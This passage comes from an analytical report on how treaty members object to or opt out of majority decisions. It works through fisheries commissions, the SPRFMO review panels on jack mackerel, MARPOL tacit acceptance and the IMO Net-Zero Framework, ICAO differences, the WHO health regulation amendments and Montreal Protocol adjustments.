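| Buoys per purse seiner | 250 from 2024, 200 from 2026 | 250 from 2026, 225 from 2028; higher limits for small fleets and small island states |
| New buoys per ship each year | 300 | 400 from 2026; more for small fleets and small island states |
| Ban on using the devices | 72 days a year by default | None |
| Register | From 2024 | From 2026 |
| Supply vessels | One per flag state from July 2024 | Three for at least 12 purse seiners from 2026, and for at least 15 from 2029 |
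| Fully biodegradable devices only | From 2027 | From 2029 |

The replacement is weaker in every row and delayed the first reduction in buoys by two years. But a limit of 250 that binds the main fleets will restrict fishing more than a limit of 200 that they have opted out of. Oman objected to the new resolution too, in a letter that IOTC (2024) circulated that September.

Resolution 24/02 also states that it supersedes 23/02, which left open whether the objections had nullified 23/02 permanently or only suspended it. If they had only suspended it, one objector could have withdrawn its objection, leaving ten, and the resolution would have revived for 20 members, possibly years later. Schatz considers this outcome absurd and argues that nullification is permanent. The NEAFC treaty supports that reading, since it bars withdrawals once objections have cancelled a measure, but the Indian Ocean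 treaty doesn't address the question. In 2024 the IOTC secretariat still listed the 11 objections as though they were active.

### Turbot and whales

Most objections lead only to uneven catch limits, but a dispute over turbot, also called Greenland halibut, ended with Canada arresting a Spanish ship. NAFO set a total catch limit of 27,000 tonnes for 1995, with 16,300 tonnes for Canada and 3,400 for the EU, whose ships had been taking much of the catch in the preceding years. The EU objected and set its own limit of 18,630 tonnes, over five times its allocation. If the EU had caught that much and the other members had caught their full quotas, the total would have reached 42,230 tonnes, 56 per cent more than NAFO intended.

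The EU was within its rights, since the NAFO treaty did not then require an objector to give reasons or limit its fishing in some other way. Canada responded outside the treaty by extending its domestic fisheries regulations to Spanish and Portuguese ships on the high seas, and on 9 March 1995 its patrol vessels seized the trawler *Estai*. The boarding took place some 245 miles from the Canadian coast, beyond Canada's 200-mile zone, according to the International Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)*. The court did not decide whether the seizure was lawful, because it ruled by 12 votes to 5 that it had no jurisdiction. Canada had excluded such disputes from its acceptance of the court's authority.

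Canada and the EU had settled by then. Their April 1995 agreement put observers on board the ships and gave the EU more turbot than NAFO's original allocation. The right to object had not resolved the dispute over shares, and the EU gained from objecting only after a confrontation at sea. Canada obtained closer supervision, which the treaty had not provided.

The International Whaling Commission has a similar procedure. Members have 90 days to object, and the window extends by another 90 if any of them does. In July 1982 they voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure needed 24 votes for a three-quarters majority and passed by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted no but let the deadline pass, so the moratorium bound them.

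The four still faced outside pressure after objecting. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. The United States threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection too. Japan ended commercial whaling in 1988 but kept killing whales under scientific research permits. Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993 as a full member of the commission.

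Iceland and Japan, which had no objection in force, both eventually left the commission. Iceland withdrew in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling that July. This fits the argument that a state able to leave one measure is less likely to leave the whole organisation. However, three countries are a small sample, and Japan had also long disagreed with the commission over whether its purpose was to manage whaling or to end it.

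### The case for and against opting out

Critics consider the right to object incompatible with majority voting because the states that a measure is meant to restrain can exempt themselves, so it binds mainly those that needed no restraint. Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF cite the IOTC's 2021 plan to rebuild the yellowfin stock, to which six members objected. They estimated that catches could reach about 440,000 tonnes, above the maximum sustainable level of 401,000 tonnes. The estimate comes from campaigners, but the objections did free those six members' fleets to exceed the limits that the other members had to observe.

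Four of those six objectors, India, Indonesia, Madagascar and Somalia, later sponsored the proposal on drifting devices. States on both sides of the 2023 dispute had thus objected to measures that threatened their own fishing. The procedure does not serve distant-water fleets alone, which helps to explain why members complain about objections but have not abolished them.

A threatened objection can also stop a proposal before any vote. The three groups report that the EU withdrew a plan for boarding ships on the high seas after China indicated that it would object. Members also dropped a rule on skipjack tuna because some governments had threatened to object to any cuts. According to SeafoodSource, RFMOs usually seek unanimous agreement and weaken measures to get it, because a majority cannot bind the members it outvotes. Counting only formal objections would miss these cases and understate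 the effect of the right to object.

Defenders of the objection window reply that the alternative may be no measure at all. A state with a large fleet might refuse to join an organisation that could bind it against its will, or might insist on a veto. FAO accepts that allowing objections may prevent a failure to agree. An RFMO that loses its largest fishing state has no authority over that state's ships, but a state that objects to one measure remains a member and is still bound by the others.

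As Schatz notes, the access rule in the Fish Stocks Agreement has weakened the first part of this defence, because the Agreement's parties can no longer keep fishing while staying outside an RFMO. An independent panel led by Lodge went further in its 2007 report, which the three tuna groups cite. It suggested that a member that refuses to apply a measure should lose access to the stock, as an outsider would. Even where the RFMO's treaty permits an objection, a party to the Agreement must cooperate in conservation and take a precautionary approach.

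Treaty negotiations nevertheless suggest that states highly value the right to opt out of measures. When NAFO revised its treaty in the 2000s, Canada proposed replacing objections with an independent review of the disputed decision. The negotiators dropped the idea because they considered an objection procedure essential. The chair of the South Pacific negotiations included a similar review in his draft, but the parties replaced it with a restricted right of objection. Both cases show what governments were prepared to accept, but not whether any of them would have stayed out of the treaty without a right to object.

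The Western and Central Pacific commission comes closest to a counterexample. An outvoted member there must ask a review panel to find the measure unlawful or discriminatory, rather than simply object. Japan, South Korea and other states with distant-water fleets joined anyway, but separate voting chambers protect them, and the commission still needs consensus to set total catches and divide them. None of the 16 bodies that Schatz compares allows a majority to impose a total catch limit without giving outvoted members a right to object or a veto.

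## Limits on objections: reasons, substitute measures and review panels

Some newer fisheries treaties keep the right to object but make it harder to use. One of the most developed examples is the convention of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which took effect in August 2012. An outvoted member can object only on grounds listed in the convention. It must also apply a substitute measure with the same effect as the one it rejects, and a panel of experts reviews both the objection and the substitute.

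### The South Pacific procedure

Article 16 of the convention makes consensus the general rule. If the chairperson considers that members have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, three quarters of those voting yes or no can adopt a measure. In 2023, 16 members voted on jack mackerel quotas. The measure needed 12 yes votes and passed by 13 to 3.

Members then have 60 days from notification to object under Article 17 (reproduced in the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2013). A member may object only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it "in form or in fact", or that it conflicts with the convention or the wider law of the sea. Discrimination in fact covers rules that look neutral but put one member at a disadvantage. A government can't object just because it wants a larger quota or finds a measure expensive.

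An objection frees the member only from the part of the measure it disputes. SPRFMO's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) confirmed that Russia, which had contested its quota, was still bound by the total catch limit. When it objects, the member must also adopt its equivalent measure, which must start on the same date as the original. Had these rules applied in 1995, the EU would have had to persuade a panel that the much larger turbot quota it set itself had the same effect as the one it rejected.

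Annex II governs the panel. The objector appoints one member, the commission's chairperson appoints another, and the two sides agree on a third, who presides. If several states object on the same grounds, a larger panel hears them together. Other members can make written and oral submissions, and the objector and the organisation share the costs. The panel has 45 days to report. The 2013 and 2023 panels took all 45, and the 2018 panel took 41.

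A panel has to decide whether the objection is justified and whether the substitute is equivalent. If it finds discrimination, it can accept the objector's substitute, recommend changes to it, or recommend a different measure. If it finds neither discrimination nor a conflict with the convention, it must still assess the substitute. An objector's exemption is subject to Annex II, so the review can bring the state back under the original measure. The annex sets different consequences for a conflict with the convention, which would cast doubt on the measure itself and not only on its treatment of one member. None of the three panels so far has found such a conflict.

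### Three disputes over jack mackerel

All three panels dealt with quotas for jack mackerel, a fish that lives on the high seas and in the national waters of Chile, Peru and Ecuador. The table gives the figures in tonnes.

| | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch limit shared among members | 360,000 | 517,582 | 981,833 |
| Objector's quota under the measure | 0 | 1,377 | 32,649 |
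| Quota the objector claimed | 19,944 | 6,500 | 35,452 |
| Discrimination found | Yes | No | Yes, in the procedure |
| Panel's recommended limit | Only what other fleets left uncaught | None | 33,974 |

The first dispute arose while the stock was severely depleted. Between 2006 and 2010 it had shrunk by an estimated 65 per cent, to 11 per cent of the size it would have been without fishing. At its first meeting, in 2013, the commission divided the catch among members in proportion to their 2010 catches. Russia had reported 41,315 tonnes for that year from one ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors who boarded the ship in Papeete had found no fishing gear, and Peruvian data showed that four Peruvian vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to it. The commission disregarded the ship's reported catch, which left Russia without a quota.

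Russia argued that the commission had no authority to review data from before the convention took effect. It set itself the quota it would have received based on its reported catch, and promised to stop fishing once the total catch of all fleets reached 360,000 tonnes. New Zealand replied that no quota for Russia could be equivalent, because any quota would raise the total catch or reduce other members' shares.

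The SPRFMO Review Panel found that giving Russia no share of the catch was unjustifiable discrimination, although it accepted that nobody had planned this result. Russia had a long history in the fishery, and other fleets stood to gain from its exclusion. But the panel also rejected Russia's substitute measure, because the other members had justified expectations based on their own quotas. It recommended that Russia start fishing only once the total catch seemed likely to fall short of 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure.

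Russia agreed to this in August, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013). Reported catches that year were 353,123 tonnes, 6,877 below the limit. The commission gave Russia a quota of 13,445 tonnes for 2014.

An article on the case, *Implementing Article 28 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement*, judges the review positive overall but warns that if a panel interprets equivalence strictly, the replacement may be just as unacceptable to the objector as the original measure. Russia won its argument about discrimination, but the panel offered it only the fish that other fleets did not catch.

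Ecuador's objection in 2018 followed a vote of 13 to 1. Members had fixed their percentage shares the year before, at a meeting Ecuador missed after a major earthquake. According to SPRFMO's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018), Ecuador said it needed 6,500 tonnes to run even one ship profitably. It argued that the commission had considered only past catches, which disadvantaged developing countries without an established high-seas fleet. It proposed taking the extra fish from a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the limit for the whole stock and the amount members had shared out.

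The panel held that the commission has wide discretion over quotas and that an objector needs compelling evidence that the commission has exceeded that discretion. Ecuador had received its first quota in 2015 without any past catch on the high seas, so past catches could not have been the only criterion. The commission had considered Ecuador's requests even though they came late, and many other members with quotas were also developing countries. The supposed reserve was not spare, because it covered fishing in Peruvian and Ecuadorian waters, where the measure did not apply. The panel added that failing to raise Ecuador's quota over a longer period might become discriminatory.

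Ecuador had transferred its entire 2018 quota to Chile before it objected, as it had done with every quota since 2015. The panel did not give Ecuador a larger share, but Ecuador obtained one through negotiation in 2020, after it agreed to apply the commission's measures in its own waters. The new share of 1.2638 per cent came to about 8,600 tonnes that year, more than Ecuador had asked for in 2018, although it now covered national waters as well as the high seas. The other members' percentages did not change. Ecuador still did little fishing under its quota, and in 2022 it transferred almost all of it and caught 5 tonnes.

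Russia's second objection, in 2023, concerned a much smaller difference. Members had increased Chile's share and provided shares for Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama, which reduced Russia's share from 3.2825 to 3.0230 per cent. Russia's quota in tonnes still rose, from 29,543 to 32,649, because the overall limit went up by a fifth. Russia claimed its old percentage, which would have added another 2,803 tonnes. It argued that the commission could not reduce its share without its consent, and that Chile's catches were large because other members had transferred quotas to Chile. China objected on similar grounds but withdrew its objection six weeks later.

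The SPRFMO Review Panel rejected the argument about consent because it would let a single member block any change in the shares. The panel also did not find enough evidence that the new shares themselves were discriminatory. Every reduced share had fallen by the same proportion, about 7.9 per cent.

The panel upheld the objection because of how members had negotiated. They had spent five days on shares meant to last ten years. Only six members had caught significant amounts of jack mackerel since 2017, and three of them, China, Peru and Russia, voted no. The ten voting members outside this group of six all supported the measure, although they either had no quota or had transferred theirs and fished little. A three-quarters majority therefore changed the shares against the wishes of half the members that actively fished the stock.

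The recommended limit of 33,974 tonnes was 15 per cent above Russia's 2022 quota. With that limit, the total catch would have exceeded the overall limit by 1,325 tonnes if every fleet had caught its full quota. The panel considered that risk small because Russia often left part of its quota uncaught, and it expected Russia to act if an overshoot became likely. This was a looser test of equivalence than the one in 2013, when Russia had to wait to see what other fleets left uncaught. The EU had asked for a remedy like the one in 2013.

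The remedy covered only 2023, whereas the disputed percentages run until 2032. It also came late in the season, as fleets had taken about 67 per cent of the year's recommended catch from the whole stock by the hearing on 26 June. SPRFMO's *Article 17*, its public list of objections, does not record whether Russia followed the recommendation. Russia had caught 27,043 tonnes in 2022, so the disputed tonnage may have made little difference to its actual fishing.

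### Other forms of review

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) adopted a weaker version of these limits when it revised its treaty. An objector must explain its reasons and declare what it will do instead. An ad hoc panel can examine the case, but its recommendations do not bind the objector. In an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP asked whether an objector that disagreed with the outcome could keep fishing. If it did, other members would have to rely on the general procedures for settling disputes between states.

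The North Pacific Fisheries Commission allows objections on the same two grounds as the South Pacific body and also requires an equivalent measure. However, the commission itself reviews the objection, at another member's request and with advice from outside experts. The states that adopted the measure therefore judge the objection to it, which makes a neutral hearing less likely but lets members renegotiate the measure at the same meeting.

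In the Western and Central Pacific commission, members cannot opt out of a measure, but one that voted no or missed the meeting has 30 days to ask for a review panel. If the panel sees no need for changes, the measure binds everyone. If the panel recommends changes, the commission must amend or revoke the measure. Members therefore remain under the same rule, whereas the South Pacific procedure can leave the objector under a different one. But no member has to apply the measure during the review, so a single request can delay it for the whole commission.

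### The high seas biodiversity treaty

Restricted objections have spread beyond fisheries. The United Nations agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement) entered into force on 17 January 2026. It allows its Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, to create protected areas on the high seas.

Article 23 of the agreement again makes consensus the general rule. Before voting on a protected area, the parties must decide by a two-thirds majority that they have exhausted all efforts to agree. They can then adopt the measure by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting. If 80 parties voted each time, 54 would have to agree to end the search for consensus and 60 would have to support the protected area.

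The decision takes effect 120 days after the meeting, and a party can object at any time before then. It may argue that the decision is discriminatory, or that it conflicts with the agreement or with the party's rights under the law of the sea. These grounds are much like those in the South Pacific. The agreement adds a third, that the party cannot practicably comply despite all reasonable efforts. This ground protects states with few resources but is harder to disprove. An objector has to adopt an equivalent measure only "to the extent practicable", and no independent panel automatically reviews its case.

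The BBNJ Agreement partly compensates for this by putting a time limit on objections. An objector must report to the Conference of the Parties on its alternative measures and renew its objection every three years. If it fails to renew, the objection lapses and the decision becomes binding on it. A weak objection could still last for years if the government keeps defending it, whereas in the South Pacific a panel tests an objection within weeks.

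The agreement requires the first Conference of the Parties to meet within a year of entry into force, by January 2027. Each proposal for a protected area must go through consultation and scientific review before a vote. The first test of the objection procedure may therefore be some years away.

### Whether review reduces objections

South Pacific members have objected only four times, counting the three objections SPRFMO lists, in 2013, 2018 and 2023, and one that China withdrew. All four concerned jack mackerel. In the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, 11 members objected to a single measure in 2023. The two bodies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that review deters objections. Jack mackerel quotas also rose as the stock recovered, which gave South Pacific members less reason to object.

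Outvoted members have still been fairly willing to object. In the three divided votes on jack mackerel in 2018, 2022 and 2023, members cast five no votes, and three of these led to objections. Peru cast the other two. It told the SPRFMO Review Panel in 2023 that the new quotas discriminated against it too, but it had not objected itself. The panel thought that the strict requirements should make members reluctant to object, which is plausible but hard to test with so few cases.

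There is better evidence that the procedure limits the damage an objection can do. No panel accepted the tonnage the objector claimed. Even if all three had, the extra catch would have been at most 5.5 per cent of the shared limit in 2013, 1 per cent in 2018 and 0.3 per cent in 2023. By comparison, the EU's objection over turbot could have raised the total catch by 56 per cent.

Catches outside the measure were a greater threat to the jack mackerel limits than objections were. In 2022, the fleets covered by the measure caught 799,425 tonnes, within their shared limit of 817,943, but the catch from the whole stock reached 959,028 tonnes, 59,028 more than the recommended maximum. Some members blamed Peru, which had not agreed to apply the measure in its own waters and so did not need to object to it there.

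## Rules that bind unless rejected, and rules with no opt-out

Treaties on shipping, aviation, health and the ozone layer also let members change technical rules without ratifying a new agreement each time. They differ mainly in what an unwilling state can do after the vote.

| Treaty | Vote needed | What cancels a rule for everyone | What one unwilling state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPOL (pollution from ships) | Two thirds of parties voting | Objections from one third of parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage | Decline the rule before it enters into force |
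| Chicago Convention (civil aviation) | Two thirds of a 36-member Council | Disapproval by a majority of all members | File a difference |
| International Health Regulations | Majority of members voting | Nothing | Reject the rule within ten months |
| Montreal Protocol (listed ozone-depleting substances) | Two thirds of parties voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | Nothing | Leave the protocol |

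### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships is the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973*, known as MARPOL. Its annexes contain the detailed rules on oil, sewage, exhaust gases and other pollutants. Under Article 16, the IMO must circulate a proposed amendment at least six months before its Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it. The committee can then adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting. IMO members that have not joined the treaty cannot vote on it.

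The committee also sets a deadline, at least ten months later, for parties to object to the amendment. The amendment fails for everyone if one third of the parties object in time, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' enclosed volume. Otherwise all parties count as having tacitly accepted it, and it enters into force six months after the deadline.

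The shortest possible time from adoption to entry into force is 10 + 6 = 16 months, or 22 months from the day IMO circulates the text. Some amendments come close to this minimum. According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025), IMO circulated a change to the certification of ships' engines on 7 October 2024, exactly six months before the committee met. The committee adopted it on 11 April 2025, with acceptance set for 1 March 2026 and entry into force for 1 September 2026, a little under 17 months after adoption. A second engine rule, adopted the same day, was due to take almost 23 months, and under IMO's resolution manufacturers have until 2028 to apply that rule to newly certified engines.

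A single party can still opt out before an amendment enters into force, by declaring either that it does not accept the amendment or that it will be bound only after giving its express approval. Parties thus have at least ten months to stop an amendment together and at least sixteen to decline it individually. Declining brings less benefit than it does in fishing. A state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and Article 5 of MARPOL forbids parties to treat the ships of non-parties more favourably. A ship registered in the objecting state can therefore still face the rule when it calls at a port in a state that accepted the amendment.

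The older method required two thirds of the parties to expressly accept an amendment, which had stalled even safety rules. Between 1966 and 1973, states adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. None received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*, and in 1974 states had to write a new convention to incorporate them. With tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

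Silence counts against an amendment under express acceptance and in its favour under tacit acceptance. MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution, had 108 parties in 2025. Leaving aside tonnage requirements, express acceptance would need 72 parties to accept an amendment in writing, while tacit acceptance needs fewer than 36 to object. If 50 states accepted in writing, 20 objected and 38 did nothing, the amendment would fail under express acceptance and succeed under tacit acceptance. A government may stay silent because it has few or no ships, or because its parliament is busy, but under express acceptance its inaction has the same effect as opposition.

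### The Net-Zero Framework

Most amendments that go through this procedure are uncontroversial. An exception was the Net-Zero Framework, a set of draft amendments to Annex VI on greenhouse gases. It would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which account for over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Between 2028 and 2035, ships would have to meet increasingly strict limits on greenhouse gases per unit of energy. Owners of ships that missed the limits would have to buy "remedial units". The proceeds would go into a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains.

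In April 2025, the committee approved the draft by roll-call vote after several governments rejected it. Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 83 Summary Report* gives the result as 63 in favour and 16 against, almost 80 per cent of the votes cast. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that 103 countries took part, so the other 24 must have abstained. The approval allowed the IMO to circulate the draft for the required six months.

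Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, calls formal votes at the IMO extremely rare and mentions only one precedent for similar work, the July 2011 vote on energy-efficiency standards for new ships. The committee adopted those standards by 49 votes to 5. China and Saudi Arabia voted against, but too few states objected afterwards to stop the standards, which took effect in January 2013. Tacit acceptance can therefore bring a contested measure into force when the majority is large and stays together.

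The committee met again from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. On the second day, the United States asked it to replace tacit with express acceptance, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Article 16 allowed this, since it lets the committee choose express acceptance when it adopts an amendment to an annex. The change would have made it much harder for the framework to take effect. Even if all 63 supporters from April had been parties to Annex VI and had sent letters of acceptance, they would have been nine short of the required two thirds. Under tacit acceptance, the 16 opponents would have needed 20 more objectors to reach the one third required to block the framework, unless they and their allies had half the world's tonnage.

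The United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower procedure suited a proposal that divided members deeply and could raise the cost of trade. Supporters replied that they had designed the framework for tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this before. They also feared that a change would make it harder to bring later rules into force. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that waiting for express acceptances could create uncertainty lasting "years or decades" and discourage investment in cleaner ships.

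Harry Conway, the committee's Liberian chair, concluded that most members wanted to keep the usual procedure, but he referred the question to a drafting group. The group's text still contained both options when the meeting ended, according to *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, reported that the challenge to tacit acceptance had made the divide among delegates clear.

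The usual procedure also posed a risk to the framework's supporters, because a few flag states could cancel an amendment that most governments wanted. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year the Net-Zero Framework* reported that by the last day supporters saw a risk that they would not win with enough authority, and noted that states with half the tonnage could overturn the result in writing. As in the fisheries commissions, the possibility of later objections affected the bargaining before the vote.

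The committee never voted on adoption. Brazil had asked for a vote, but Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and the IMO's legal staff advised that a procedural motion takes precedence, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* by the campaign group Seas At Risk. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). A notice from IMO (2025) confirms the adjournment but gives no vote count, and LISCR explains that the IMO releases no record of the discussions until the session ends.

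The motion to postpone needed a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast, whereas adopting the framework would have needed two thirds. The 49 votes against delay do not show exactly how many states would have supported the framework. China and India voted to postpone, although India had called tacit acceptance crucial on the second day. But even if all 21 abstainers had joined the 49, they would have made up only 55 per cent of the 127 delegations. Assuming all of these delegations could vote on adoption, the framework would have needed support from states that had voted for delay.

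The United States had also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, as WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports. The effect of these threats is hard to separate from governments' own doubts about the cost. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support in April to abstention in October.

Members were still almost evenly split when the committee met in spring 2026. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counted 55 countries that spoke for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it. These figures are approximate, because they total 106 and the same article says that nearly 100 delegations spoke. The committee set up a working group and allowed members to submit new amendments (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*, 2026). It also planned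 to resume the adjourned session on 4 December (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026).

That session did not take place. The working group failed to settle the dispute in November, and the committee extended its meeting into 4 December instead. Carbon Brief reports that members approved an outline of a weaker package as the basis for further talks. The outline replaces the two sets of emission limits with a single set that would divide at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies comply by investing in projects that decarbonise shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The approval was not binding, and the outline may not win enough votes for adoption either.

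MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* forecasts further meetings in April and October 2027 and no carbon price before 2029. Much of this delay is due to the sixteen-month minimum between adoption and entry into force, because a text adopted in October 2027 could not enter into force before February 2029. At its April 2025 session, the committee adopted the new engine rules and approved the framework. Tacit acceptance shortened the wait for the engine rules, but it begins only after adoption, so it could not help a framework that members were unwilling to adopt.

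### Aviation standards and filed differences

In civil aviation, states find it even harder to cancel a rule collectively, but a single state can depart from one much more easily. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes its technical standards as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The standards cover many subjects, including pilots' licences, aircraft safety and air traffic control.

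A Council of 36 states adopts these standards for ICAO's 193 members. Article 90 of the convention requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, so 24 states, about one eighth of the membership, can adopt a standard. ICAO then sends the standard to all members, and it takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of members register disapproval. That would take 97 states, and it has never happened. The threshold is much higher than the one third of parties that can stop a MARPOL amendment, even though most ICAO members have no vote on the Council.

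Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary, but the state must notify ICAO of the difference. The United States, for example, gives pilots altimeter settings in inches of mercury, while the ICAO standard uses hectopascals. For an amended standard, a state has 60 days from adoption to give notice or say what it intends to do. ICAO then informs the other members. Unlike an objecting member of the South Pacific fisheries organisation, the state does not have to prove discrimination or adopt an equivalent measure.

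Article 38 is closer to a duty to disclose than a right to object. A pilot can fly safely under an unfamiliar rule if the airline knows about it in advance, but an undisclosed difference can be dangerous. The main weakness is that a government can fail both to comply and to notify ICAO. Article 38 alone does not reveal such cases, although ICAO also audits its members.

A state that departs from safety standards also risks losing access to foreign airspace. Under Article 33, other members must recognise its aircraft certificates and pilots' licences only if its requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards, so a lower standard may be of little use to its airlines abroad. Over the high seas, the rules of the air established under the convention apply, and Article 12 does not let states substitute their own. Two aircraft in the same airspace need the same rule about which of them gives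 way, so a national exception there would endanger other countries' passengers.

### The health regulations and the American rejection

The International Health Regulations cover how countries report disease outbreaks and what measures they take at their borders. The World Health Assembly, in which all members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, can amend them by a simple majority, although it normally seeks consensus. An amendment then binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation within a fixed period. However many states reject an amendment, it still binds the others.

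The regulations adopted in 2005 gave states 18 months to reject an amendment and brought it into force after 24. In 2022 the Assembly shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months, counted from the date the WHO's director-general notifies states. Four countries rejected that change and kept the longer timetable, so the same amendment can have different deadlines for different states.

The Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. They created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The director-general notified states on 19 September 2024, so most of them had until 19 July 2025 to object. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. The amendments entered into force for most other parties in September 2025, while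 the earlier text remained in force for the United States.

The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments threatened national sovereignty and could allow the WHO to order lockdowns or travel restrictions. The text does not support the claim about lockdowns, because the regulations define the WHO's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments did not change that. They had a stronger point about procedure. The amendments would have bound the United States unless it sent a letter of rejection, even though it was already leaving the WHO, because states outside the organisation can be parties to the regulations.

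Tacit acceptance therefore required the American government to take a position by a set date, but left it free to choose any position. It did not have to give reasons or offer a substitute measure. The regulations are stricter about reservations, which are only partial exits. If at least a third of the other states object to a reservation and the state that made it does not withdraw it, the Health Assembly can vote on whether the reservation is compatible with the regulations' purpose, a test that does not apply to the outright rejection of an amendment.

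### Ozone controls that bind every party

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, does not let an outvoted state opt out of adjustments. Its 198 parties can adjust the amount and timing of cuts in the production and consumption of substances already on the treaty's lists. Under Article 2(9), they must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting and make every effort to agree by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

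An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally enters into force six months after the United Nations notifies them. Parties cannot cancel it by objecting, however many do, and no party can opt out. The only way for a government to escape an adjustment is to leave the whole protocol, which requires a year's notice. Leaving is expensive because the protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it.

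The two-group rule replaced an earlier one based on consumption. In 1987, the two thirds in favour also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave large industrial economies most of the power and developing countries little reason to join. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to replace this rule, while they were trying to bring in China and India. Nearly 150 of today's parties count as developing countries, more than two thirds of the total, so a two-thirds vote alone would let them tighten the controls without any support from the others. Requiring a majority in each group prevents either from imposing an adjustment on the other, much as the two chambers of the Western and Central Pacific fisheries commission protect the distant-water fleets.

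Other parts of the bargain made the loss of an opt-out easier to accept. Adjustments apply only to chemicals that a state has already agreed to control. Developing countries received later deadlines and, under the London agreement, a fund to pay the extra costs of replacing the chemicals. The protocol also requires expert assessments at least every four years, so governments knew that the parties would revisit the limits as the science developed. States accepted these features together, so it is difficult to say which mattered most.

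The parties have used adjustments to bring forward several deadlines. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. In 2007 the parties brought forward the end of most consumption of HCFCs, a common replacement for CFCs, by ten years. The power to bind a minority may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have not tested whether an outvoted state would comply. An American appeals court has also doubted whether later decisions of the parties are enforceable in US courts.

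The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a new substance. They have added substances by amending the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A government that agreed to phase out CFCs accepted that the schedule might change, but did not agree to regulate whatever chemical replaced them. A new substance can affect different companies, require different technology and cost much more, so governments and their parliaments have kept the power to decide whether to accept it.

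Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) show why states might insist on this. Manufacturers adopted them as substitutes for CFCs and HCFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so controlling them extended an ozone treaty into climate policy. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019, after more than the required 20 states had ratified it. It did not bind the United States until January 2023, after the Senate had approved it by 69 votes to 27. Ratification also allowed the parties to adjust HFC limits by a two-thirds vote, so they could later tighten the American limits without new Senate approval.

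## National duties and how they are checked

ICCAT can give the European Union a tuna quota, but it cannot fine a skipper or withdraw a fishing licence. Its members hold those powers, and a measure in force has little effect at sea until their governments use them.

### From ICCAT to one fishing vessel

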